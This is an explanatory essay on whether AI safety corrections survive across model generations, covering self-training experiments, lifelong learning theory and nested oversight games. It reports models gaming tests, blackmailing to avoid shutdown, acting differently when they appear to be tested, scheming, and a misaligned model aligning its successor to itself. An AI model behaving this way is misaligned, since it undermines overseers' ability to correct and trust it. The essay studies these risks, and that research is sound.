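The last two systems kept the same model parameters throughout. The Qwen3-Coder agent had only read its own notes on solving earlier programming problems. The other agent's final workflow also looked harmless. It produced three answers and selected one, but it tended to select the most detailed, which could be the most dangerous if the request was malicious.

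Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in every self-trained model they tested, even when the self-training data contained no explicitly unsafe material. A further round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Telling the Qwen3-Coder agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A correction that is only partly restored may need several more attempts, which would add to the cumulative total.

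Each of these systems is an update to an existing model or agent, not a new generation in the sense used here. The experiments also left out protections that a careful developer would use, such as replaying safety data throughout. They are evidence that corrections do not survive by default, but they do not measure what share of corrections a leading developer loses between releases.

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. They located the internal features that raise the probability of refusal, fewer than 2% of the total, and added a penalty during training for changing how those features respond. The models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests, and their reasoning improved as much as before. The protection also held in a longer test of 5,000 steps. However, the method led the models to wrongly refuse some harmless requests, under 18% according to the paper.

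They prove that if a measure of how far these features have moved from the original model stays below ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most C√ε, for some constant C. If developers instead measured each model against its immediate predecessor, K generations could shift refusals by K times as much, and the permitted changes would have to shrink quickly to keep their sum finite. The guarantee does not cover a new base model, since developers would first have to find the corresponding features in it.

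Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, likewise measured drift from the starting point. They had one model, Qwen3-8B, revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual tasks for up to 20 cycles. They tracked how far each answer had moved with an index that combined changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the spread of answers. The process would stop if a cycle crossed a threshold of 0.44, and the average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Answers improved by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on factual questions. The coding and mathematics tasks produced no violations of the constraints set for them, while the factual tasks produced 170, mostly fabrications.

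These results provide little evidence about whether corrections carry over between models, because Sahoo and colleagues prompted the same model again in each cycle without retraining it. They also ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the safeguards' effect is unknown. They report two different figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

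*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve without changing their parameters, found 514 test cases in which an agent failed only after improving and 242 in which it failed only before. Agents also completed more tasks after improving in all but one of the setups. The counts suggest that self-improvement can introduce more failures than it removes, but they are not rates for ordinary use because the test method searches for situations that provoke failures.

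### Where new corrections come from

Even if every correction carried over, a new model could still fail in ways its predecessors could not. For example, a model that only writes text cannot delete a database, so its developers never had to correct it for doing so. If they give its successor access to a database, they have to teach it which deletions need permission.

A model given longer tasks will fail on more of them even if it has no new abilities. If it makes a serious mistake on 0.01% of steps, independently of the others, it makes at least one in about 0.2% of 20-step tasks but in 18% of 2,000-step tasks. Some failures appear only after a model has accumulated a lot of experience. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the 60th, so a 20-round test would have missed the problem. Shortly before the change, the agent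 had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers.

Acceptable behaviour can become a failure in a new setting. In another of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent built a tool to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. An old correction that carries over can also become a fault if the developers change their rules, as in the earlier example of giving nurses dosage information.

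Training from a new base model loses old corrections and creates a need for new ones. Even if developers replay every safety example they have, the new base has learned from different text and may respond badly to requests that its predecessor always handled well. These first-time failures are easy to confuse with lost corrections. Developers can tell the two apart only if they have a record of which failures earlier models had.

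Old tests also become less informative if a successor recognises them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models may comply differently when they appear to be in training. A successor that behaves well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere needs a correction that the tests will not reveal, so its correction budget seems small until users report the failures.

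Repeated correction might even encourage failures of this sort. For example, a coding model might delete tests its program cannot pass. If the developers penalise every deletion they find, the next model might weaken the tests instead. If they penalise that too, a later model might leave the tests alone but write code that recognises them. Each generation would need fewer corrections than the last, which would look like success, even though the models had become more inclined to put finishing the task above doing it properly. Gong and colleagues call such a shift *intent drift*. They caution that studies of deceptive behaviour and of harmful side effects of fine-tuning do not by themselves establish drift across updates, so this example remains hypothetical.

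### The sharp left turn

Some researchers expect many new corrections to become necessary at once. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute coined the phrase *sharp left turn* for a transition in which an AI system's capabilities start to work in a far wider range of situations, but the training that made it behave well does not.

One argument for this outcome is that reasoning and planning help with almost any task, so a model gets better at them even when its developers have designed the task badly. Good behaviour is a much narrower target. If the people who rate answers slightly prefer flattery to honesty, training teaches the model to flatter, and practice at mathematics does not correct this.

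A further argument is that, once training ends, greater intelligence tends to remove a model's false beliefs but not its unintended goals. A model with a wrong rule for converting time zones will schedule meetings at the wrong hour, and a capable one can work out why. A model that has learned to flatter people gets no such signal, because the people seem pleased. Its flattery may even help it achieve its goals. Humans are the usual precedent. Natural selection gave them intelligence and a desire for sex, and they used the intelligence to invent contraception, without feeling any need to realign their desires with reproduction.

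Optimists reply that language models, unlike the products of natural selection, learn what people value from human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that pretraining produces models that understand human values "fairly innately". Developers can then refer to ideas such as honesty without building them from scratch, and a successor that understands honesty better may apply an old correction more widely than its predecessor. But a model may understand honesty and still flatter its users, because understanding a value doesn't ensure that the model acts on it.

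Optimists also reply that progress has been gradual. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. Garriga-Alonso adds that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Because of such considerations, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

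People who expect a sharp left turn can accept all the evidence of gradual progress because they think the turn has not happened yet. Leike himself describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once they clearly are. The two sides disagree about how far experience with one generation applies to the next, and a run of manageable generations supports the optimists only if the next one is much like them.

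An abrupt change between generations is dangerous because it could raise the hazard, the chance of a failure that nobody can correct. A model that suddenly became able to resist its developers might need only one correction, but they could no longer make it. A single abrupt change would not make the cumulative total infinite, since even a generation that lost every earlier correction and needed 10,000 new ones would add only a finite number.

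### A simple model of carry-over

A formula can combine lost corrections with new needs. It is an illustration, not an estimate for real models. Let N_k be the number of corrections that generation k needs and no earlier generation did, and let λ_k be the share of all earlier corrections that it has lost. Its correction budget is then

M_k = N_k + λ_k × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_{k−1}).

Suppose each generation needs ten new corrections and loses 10% of the earlier ones, which developers must then repeat. The first generation needs ten corrections, and the second needs 11 because it has lost one of the first ten. The tenth needs 19 because it has lost nine of the 90 introduced before it. The first ten generations need 145 corrections in total. From the twelfth generation onwards, developers repeat more old corrections than they make new ones.

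The table compares this case with others. The fractions are expected numbers of corrections.

| New needs per generation | Share of old corrections lost | Budget of generation 10 | Total after 10 | Total after 100 | With no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 10 | 10% | 19 | 145 | 5,950 | unlimited |
| 10, halving each time | none | 0.02 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
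| 10, halving each time | 10% | 2.02 | 36.0 | 216 | unlimited |
| 10, halving each time | 10% in generation 2, then halving | 0.03 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

In the fourth row, new needs shrink almost to zero and total only 20 across all generations. But each generation loses 10% of the accumulated corrections, which approach 20, so the budgets fall from 10 to 6, 4 and 3 and then level off near 2. By then, almost all the corrections developers make are repeats.

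The total is finite only if the new needs and the shares lost both have finite sums. The total is made up of new needs and repeated corrections, so the sum of new needs must be finite. From the second generation onwards, the stock of earlier corrections is at least N₁ and at most the sum of all new needs. The total number of repeats is therefore at least N₁ × (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) and at most the sum of all new needs × (λ₂ + λ₃ + …). If the first generation needed at least one correction, the repeats have a finite total exactly when the shares lost do.

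Without protection, a model could lose a large share of its corrections. The Qwen model in Liu and colleagues' experiment stopped refusing about 29% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. If each of those refusals had been a separate correction, λ would be about 0.3, and with ten new needs per generation the tenth budget would be 37. In practice, many refusals probably depend on the same few corrections, so a model may lose a large group of them at once or none. The formula gives only the average loss, so it doesn't show these jumps.

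It also counts a repeated correction the same as a new one, although repeats often take less work and carry less risk. If a regression test finds the old failure before release, the failure need not harm anyone outside the company. If the successor passes the test and fails only in use, the damage may be irreversible. If failures of this second kind keep recurring indefinitely, and each has the same small chance of being uncorrectable, one eventually will be, even if no new kind of failure appears.

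## Learning what successive models have in common

Keeping old corrections does not help with failures that no earlier model showed, but new failures may resemble old ones. After 20 generations, developers might know most of the ways a model can go wrong and need only find out which ones affect the next model, and how badly. Each new model would then need a small adjustment instead of a long series of corrections.

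Learning theorists study this possibility as *lifelong learning*, in which a learner faces a series of tasks that share a structure it does not know at first. The learner tries to discover this structure along the way so that later tasks take less effort. For AI models, a task could be finding the right filter for one generation, meaning the rule for when to block the model's own answer. An adversary who can choose every filter freely can force new mistakes in each generation. Lifelong learning restricts that choice by assuming that all the filters are built from the same few parts.

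### Filters made from ten patterns

Suppose developers record 1,000 features of every exchange with a model, such as its length, whether it mentions money and whether the model used a tool. A filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the answer if the total is above zero. Each generation needs different weights. But suppose every generation's faults are a mixture of the same ten patterns, such as flattery, invented facts and acting without permission, and each pattern is a list of 1,000 weights. Anyone who knew the patterns could then build a new model's filter by finding ten numbers, the strength of each pattern, instead of 1,000.

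Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, work out how much this saves. They consider m tasks with d features and k hidden dimensions, which here are the 1,000 features and the ten patterns. For every task, the learner must find a filter that is wrong on at most a share ε of exchanges. Finding one filter on its own takes on the order of d/ε labelled examples, so m separate filters take dm/ε. Their algorithm needs on the order of

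dk^1.5/ε + km/ε

examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the one-off cost of discovering the patterns, and the second is the cost of finding k strengths for each of m filters. The table ignores constants and gives all costs as multiples of 1/ε.

| Tasks | Separate filters | Shared patterns | Shared patterns, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 330 |
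| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 42,000 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 132,000 | 13 |

Sharing needs more examples than separate learning until about the 32nd task, which a developer releasing two models a year would reach after 16 years. After that it saves many examples, but it still needs at least ten per task. Even a learner that knew the patterns from the start would need examples to find how strong they are in each new model, so the total keeps growing with m.

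Cao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for learners that find individual filters with a standard single-task method, which may return any filter within the requested accuracy. The proof uses 2^k tasks, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so the 1,000-task row is roughly the right length for ten patterns.

The proof also shows why discovering the patterns takes dk^1.5 and not just dk. Suppose the learner's first ten filters each isolate one pattern, and each is slightly wrong in the same direction. A later filter that combines all ten equally gives each a weight of 1/√10, so the ten small errors add up to √10, or about 3.2, times the size of one. If that exceeds the permitted error, the learner must find the combined filter from scratch, which does not improve its knowledge of the patterns. The same problem may then recur with an enormous number of other combinations.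 To avoid this, the learner must learn the early filters about √k times more accurately than the early tasks require. A developer who stops improving the first models once they are good enough may therefore have learned too little to help with later ones.

### A limited number of fresh starts

The number of tasks that must be learned from scratch can stop growing, even though the total number of examples grows forever. Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2014), in *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding*, analyse a procedure in which the learner finds the first filter from scratch and stores it. For each new task, it first tries to build a good enough filter by mixing the stored ones. If that fails, it finds a new filter from scratch and stores it too.

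With k underlying patterns, this procedure starts from scratch at most k times, however many tasks follow. Every stored filter points in a direction that no mixture of the earlier ones could match, and a k-dimensional space has room for only k such directions. The full proof is harder because the stored filters are only approximately right. Two of them can each lie within about six degrees of the correct direction while the plane through them is at right angles to the correct plane. This can happen when the two correct directions are close together, because small errors in either one can then tilt the plane a lot. The learner avoids this problem by storing only filters that differ clearly from earlier ones and learning those very accurately.

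Guaranteeing that accuracy for 1,000 tasks at an error rate of 1% takes about a billion examples, ignoring constants, which is ten times as many as learning every filter separately. Cao and colleagues' algorithm needs about four million, but its limit on fresh starts is higher, on the order of k·log(log k/ε), or about 54 in this example, again ignoring constants. Developers who worry much more about new kinds of failure than about the cost of labelling might still prefer the older method.

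The limit on how many tasks must be learned from scratch also applies beyond linear filters. In *Lifelong Learning in Costly Feature Spaces* (Balcan, Blum and Nagarajan, 2017), the learner tries to look up as few features as possible, much as a doctor might limit medical tests. The tasks include decision trees built from K unknown subtrees, and the learner has to learn at most K of the trees from scratch. For 1,000 trees of depth five, with 1,000 features and ten shared subtrees, it looks up on the order of 60,000 features across all the trees for each training example per tree, compared with a million if it learns every tree separately.

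Balcan, Blum and Nagarajan also allow some tasks to have nothing in common with the rest. With 1,000 related tasks, ten shared parts and 1,000 features, the guarantee still holds if there are about ten unrelated tasks, and sharing becomes futile only at roughly 98,000. But these figures cover only the work on the related tasks. A developer would have to start afresh on every unrelated model, so an endless supply of them would remove the limit.

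A fresh start corresponds to a new kind of failure, one that the known patterns do not describe. Finding new strengths for known patterns is closer to routine adjustment. New kinds of failure can therefore be finite in number while routine failures continue forever. If ten new kinds ever appear and each has a 1% chance of being uncorrectable, the chance of correcting all ten is about 90%. But routine failures never stop, so if each has the same small chance of being uncorrectable, one eventually will be. Limiting the number of new kinds of failure is enough only if the chance that a routine failure is uncorrectable also shrinks quickly toward zero.

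As with mistake bounds, the limit does not determine when failures needing extensive correction occur, so the tenth pattern may first appear in the 500th generation.

### How much generations differ

Successive models might need similar settings rather than share hidden patterns. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) studies this case. *Meta-learning* means using earlier tasks to get better at learning later ones. Each of m tasks lasts n rounds, and in each round the learner chooses a setting, such as a list of filter weights, and incurs a loss. Regret again compares the learner with the best fixed choice, but here each task has its own best setting. The losses must be convex, so that moving straight towards the best setting never increases the total loss.

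In the simplest version, the learner starts each task from the average of the best settings for earlier tasks and then improves it in small steps. Let D be the width of the whole space of settings and D* the greatest distance between the best settings of any two tasks. The average regret per task is then at most on the order of

(D* + D·log m/(D*·m)) × √n.

For D = 10, D* = 1 and n = 100, this gives a regret limit of about 33 after ten tasks, 15 after 100 and 10.7 after 1,000, compared with 100 for a learner that ignores earlier tasks. Learning from earlier tasks removes most of the regret, but a floor of D*√n, here 10, remains. Khodak and colleagues prove that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. The best setting moves with every task, and the learner cannot know in which direction until the task has begun. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning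 Methods* (2019) treats estimating how similar the tasks are as a separate learning problem, whose regret is also spread over all m tasks.

The floor is zero only when one setting is best for every generation. The formula no longer applies because it divides by D*, which is then zero, but the whole sequence can be treated as one long task of mn rounds. The standard limit on its total regret is on the order of D√(mn). With the same figures, that is about 3,200 for 1,000 tasks, or 3.2 per task. Regret per task approaches zero as m grows, but the limit on the total still grows with the square root of m, so a zero floor does not guarantee a finite total. The total is guaranteed to be finite if the target is fixed and belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension, because one mistake bound then covers the entire sequence.

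The total can also stay finite if the generations differ less and less. Let s be the distance between the learner's starting point and the best setting for a task. Khodak and colleagues' within-task bound implies that, with a well-chosen step size, regret on the task is at most proportional to s√n. If the distances have a finite sum, the total regret is also finite.

The total distance a learner has to cover depends on where it starts in each generation. Suppose the best settings approach a limit and halve the remaining distance with each generation. A learner that starts from the latest setting has half as far to go each time, so the total is finite. If it starts from the average of all earlier settings, the first few models continue to pull that average away from the limit. Its distance in generation k is then roughly proportional to 1/k, and the total grows without bound. Developers who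 give their oldest models as much weight as their newest could therefore lose the benefit of convergence.

*Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (Alquier, Mai and Pontil, 2016) gives separate bounds for the loss from searching for a shared structure and the loss from using it. Its learner considers many candidate *representations*, or ways of describing the data, and after each task puts less weight on those that did badly. If losses lie between zero and one and there are 1,024 candidates, not knowing the best one adds at most 0.19 to the average loss over 100 tasks and 0.06 over 1,000. The limit on the loss from fitting each new task stays the same regardless of the number of tasks. Unlike the work on shared patterns, this analysis does not assume that any candidate is perfect, so the total loss added by the search has no fixed limit, and its bound grows with the square root of the number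 of tasks.

### More general representations

Language models are far more complicated than linear filters. Cao and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear features, using k times the resources. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025) point out in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* that this extension rests on an assumption that may fail even for small neural networks. Their method works with much more general representations. For each new task, the learner uses only a few examples to test whether its current representation supports a good predictor. If the test fails, the learner collects more examples and fits a new representation to all the tasks that have failed the test so far.

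A quantity that Wang and colleagues call the *task-eluder dimension* limits the number of failed tests. It is, roughly, the greatest number of tasks in a row that can each rule out a representation that fitted all the earlier tasks. Suppose developers have two descriptions of a fault, "the model flatters people" and "the model agrees with people", and both fit every model so far. A new model that praises people's essays while disputing their conclusions would rule out the second description. For linear representations, the dimension is at most on the order of k·log(1/ε), and for a finite list of candidate representations, it is at most twice the length of the list. It does not depend on the number of tasks. The effort of testing each new task keeps adding up, so again only the fresh starts have a finite total.

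Wang and colleagues tried the method on 50 tasks at a time:

| Tasks | Average number of representations fitted |
|---|---|
| Artificial data, three hidden dimensions, low noise | 3.0 |
| Artificial data, eight hidden dimensions, low noise | 8.0 |
| Telling one handwritten digit from five others | 4.9 |
| Telling one type of object from five others in photographs | 8.0 |

The photograph tasks used a network with more than 11 million parameters, so the method can work outside simple linear problems. But all 50 tasks drew on the same ten types of object, so they shared a good deal of structure by design. The experiment cannot show how often the method would need a new representation if the types of object kept changing.

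The finite limit also depends on how closely the representation must fit earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues require the sum of the errors it adds on all earlier tasks to be small. If each error only has to be small on its own, they can construct an infinite sequence of linear tasks in which the learner still has something new to learn from every task. The looser condition therefore cannot guarantee that fresh starts eventually end, though not every learner would necessarily keep failing. If a representation fits each old model slightly imperfectly, enough uncertainty may remain for new surprises to continue indefinitely.

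Their learner must also know the lowest achievable error rate on each task. Suppose a filter built from known patterns misjudges about 8% of a new model's answers. A new pattern may have appeared, or this model's answers may be harder to judge. For a noisy linear problem, Wang and colleagues prove that telling such cases apart takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square root of d, even when there are few known patterns. Developers rarely know the lowest achievable error rate, so they may mistake a new kind of failure for ordinary noise.

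### From tasks to model generations

All these results measure examples, looked-up features or regret, not corrections. Developers can collect thousands of labelled examples in tests and find that the model handles most of them well, so a growing number of examples does not prove that every generation needs a correction.

One can estimate the effect on corrections with the halving algorithm. Suppose every weight in a filter can take one of eight values. A filter with 1,000 free weights then has 8^1,000 possible versions, and the halving algorithm makes at most 3,000 mistakes before it finds the right one. If developers already know the ten patterns and need only their strengths, each with eight possible values, there are 8^10 versions and the limit is 30 mistakes. Shared structure can thus lower the limit on a correction budget a hundredfold, but the limit falls to zero only if developers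 can also predict the strengths.

The sample bounds also allow a permanent share of errors. A filter that is wrong on 1% of exchanges makes 10,000 mistakes in a million, so reaching that error rate does not use up the correction budget. Reducing the allowed error rate ε leaves fewer mistakes, but the number of examples required grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The linear results also assume that exchanges follow a well-behaved probability distribution, such as a bell curve, but an attacker will look for the exchanges that the filter gets wrong.

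Different generations of models may share some fixed structure, because they learn from much of the same text and the people who rate their answers tend to reward similar things. Liu and colleagues found a small set of refusal features, which suggests that the structure within one model can be simple, but the next model may not share it.

Several changes between generations could break it:

- A new ability can bring faults that the old features do not record. A filter that looks only at text cannot recognise a harmful database command.
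- A new base model can change what the features mean. If the filter reads the model's internal activity, feature 212 in the new model may have nothing to do with feature 212 in the old one.
- The patterns themselves can drift. Balcan, Blum and Vempala's guarantee tolerates filters that lie slightly outside the shared space, but a slow drift in one direction eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance.
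- Developers may train the known patterns out of each new model. The faults that remain would then tend to be those the known patterns do not cover, so using the shared structure would make it less useful.

Even a slow supply of new patterns removes the limit. If one appears every five generations, fresh starts never end, and the routine adjustments grow too, because there are 20 strengths to find for the 100th filter and 200 for the 1,000th. The number of fresh starts is finite only if new patterns eventually stop appearing. Lifelong learning theory assumes this by fixing k in advance, so it isn't evidence that the assumption holds for AI models.

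Developers also have to notice when they need a fresh start. In the theory, each new task comes with correctly labelled examples, and a poor fit shows that the old patterns no longer suffice. In practice, developers choose many of their test cases with known failures in mind. A model with an unfamiliar fault might pass those tests, and its developers would then make a small adjustment even though they needed to start again.

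## Using each model to check the next

Developers can ask an earlier model to help look for unfamiliar faults that they might overlook. At Anthropic, Claude models already do most of the alignment researchers' reading of test transcripts. Many researchers hope to extend such help into a chain, in which each trusted model helps people align the next. An *aligned* model is one whose aims match what its developers intended, so it behaves well even where nobody can check.

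Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan in order to criticise it. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. It needs a trustworthy first model and a step that extends trust from any model to its successor. For that step, people must be able to trust Agent N+1's intentions and also judge its research well enough to rely on that research when they assess Agent N+2.

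The main benefit of using each model to check the next is that developers can correct failures before release, which lowers the hazard. Checking alone does not lower the correction budget, because developers still have to correct every failure the checker finds, and a good checker may find more of them. The budget falls only if the earlier model also helps with the research, so that its successor has fewer faults to begin with.

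### The case for the chain

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because it is within their own expertise. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

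Leike's main evidence that this is within reach comes from automated audits. One model tries to provoke misbehaviour by inventing a situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it two months later. Many earlier models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic added some training data against this kind of behaviour, and its rate fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there, as we would expect if the correction carried over to later models.

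Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and a model might do well on them because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the finished model was less aware of them and better behaved. That suggests the improvement was mostly real. Leike also concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard *fuzzy tasks*, such as deciding which research idea deserves a month of work, which lack clear criteria for success. He thinks researchers can partly compensate by having models try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate them several times.

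Defenders of the chain also rely on each step being small. A reply to an essay by Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger points out that model N+1 is less capable than model N for most of its training. Model N can therefore help give it good values early, while it is still easy to supervise, and developers can try to preserve those values as training continues.

A chain might also tolerate small mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people notice and correct its errors, and he has argued that corrigible systems lie in a broad "basin of attraction". A slightly flawed but corrigible model would help people build a less flawed successor, much as a ball released on the side of a bowl rolls towards the bottom. Hubinger likewise wants developers to make alignment a stable basin, so that later training does not easily push a model out of it.

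Even in a perfect basin, the total number of corrections could grow without limit. Suppose each model inherits half of its predecessor's flaws and acquires ten new ones. The number of flaws per model settles near 20, whereas it would grow forever if each model inherited all of them. But every generation still needs about 20 corrections, so the total would stay finite only if the new flaws died out as well. An abrupt change such as the sharp left turn could also carry a model over the edge of the basin.

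### Doubts about the inductive step

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are well aligned. He thinks this is weak evidence about later ones, because people can still read what current models do and recognise misbehaviour. Once a model's work is too complex for people to follow, they have no reliable answer to compare it with. A developer could then train away every fault people notice and still leave faults they can't detect.

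Hubinger worries most about models trained by trial and error on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, so training may favour models that seek them. A model with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He says developers have barely encountered it because they have not yet done much training of that kind.

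He supports automating alignment research but doubts that it can replace human work on the hard problems. Developers have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of the problems they built it to solve. They also have to understand those problems well enough to tell whether it is making progress, and a race between companies may leave them little time.

A misaligned model used as a researcher is dangerous even if it cannot escape or seize power. In a discussion of the essay, Hubinger explains that it could align its successor to itself instead of to people, and leave that more capable model to pursue its goals. Each model would then pass the misalignment to the next, and later models would not correct it, because each takes its standards from the one before.

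The evidence that a weaker party can supervise a stronger one is mixed. The reply to Hubinger cites a "sandwiching" experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have outperformed the model simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

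Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments in which participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiments tested people and simple methods, so an AI checker might do better. But a checker that has learned that its successor is usually right may defer to it as the participants did.

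Capable AI systems may have trouble with successors too. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* (2022) imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To run on faster hardware, it must build a successor with a different internal structure. It can copy its own parameters, an advantage that human developers lack, but it does not fully understand its own workings either, so it cannot be certain that the successor shares its goal. If a reasonable effort preserves the goal 99% of the time, each successor brings a 1% risk of losing it, and over enough successors the AI will almost certainly lose it.

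The essay grants that a superintelligent AI could devote far more resources to checking each successor, but not if it has rivals. In its example, a paperclip-making AI has devised a two-day test for successors when it discovers a competing AI that hardly tests its own. It must release its successor within two hours or fall behind for good, so it shortens the test. Commenters replied that an AI could avoid the problem by choosing designs that are easier to verify. The author answered that such designs may always perform somewhat worse, so less careful rivals would keep their advantage. An aligned model helping its developers could face the same pressure from a competing company.

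### Nested scalable oversight

These disputes are hard to settle by argument alone because they depend on how often a step succeeds and how that rate changes along the chain. Engels and colleagues try to estimate both. They treat each step as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a usually more capable model that tries to evade it, the Houdini. They use *nested scalable oversight* to mean a sequence of these games in which each model that passes becomes the overseer in the next.

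They measure skill with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each model gets one score for overseeing and another for evading oversight, based on its results against other models. Engels and colleagues compare these scores with the model's general capability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model cannot play properly, so small gains in capability make no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises linearly with capability until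 the model plays about as well as the game permits, and then it levels off.

The table describes the four games and gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Each estimate uses the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
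|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model put into a program | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play that a third model narrates | Overseer | 9.4% |

All the steps must succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each. This creates a trade-off. Dividing the gap into more steps makes each step easier but gives the chain more places to break. Suppose both skills rise one point for each point of general capability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. It has to bridge a gap of 800 points. The formula then gives:

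| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best here. Releasing models in smaller increments therefore makes oversight safer only up to a point. If the game favours the overseen model even when the overseer is equally capable, a single step is best.

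The success rates are rough. Debate's 51.7% is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It is not directly comparable with the rates for the other games, which a random player almost never wins. The 14 models that Engels and colleagues studied span only 274 points of general capability, so the rates for a gap of 400 are extrapolated. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and multiplied the results. Their models role-played evading oversight because a prompt told them to, which is very different from actually escaping it.

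The slopes are uncertain too. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor was no more likely to fool the overseer if a stronger model had written it. The overseen model's advantage may therefore shrink once all models can program well enough. In Debate, the judge's skill rose with capability on three sets of questions but hardly changed on a fourth.

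### When an endless chain can succeed

One can deduce from the Elo formula what it would take for such a chain to continue forever. Suppose each model is more capable than its predecessor by the same number of points, and both skills rise in straight lines. The overseer's lead then changes by a fixed number of points, d, at every step. If the lead at step k is A_k, the step fails with probability

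1 / (1 + 10^(A_k/400)).

If the overseer's skill rises faster than the overseen model's, d is positive. Once its lead is large, the failure probability is close to 10^(−A_k/400), so each further step multiplies it by about 10^(−d/400), which is 0.75 for d = 50. The failure probabilities therefore fall geometrically and have a finite sum, so an endless chain has a positive chance of success. If the two skills rise equally fast, the failure probability stays constant and the chain eventually breaks. If the overseen model's skill rises faster, failure becomes more likely with every step. The next table gives some cases.

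| Lead at the first step | Change per step | Success after 10 steps | After 100 | With no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +50 | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 400 | +50 | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| 400 | +50 until the lead reaches 800 | 69% | 28% | 0 |
| 400 | None | 39% | 0.007% | 0 |
| 400 | −50 | 2% | almost 0 | 0 |

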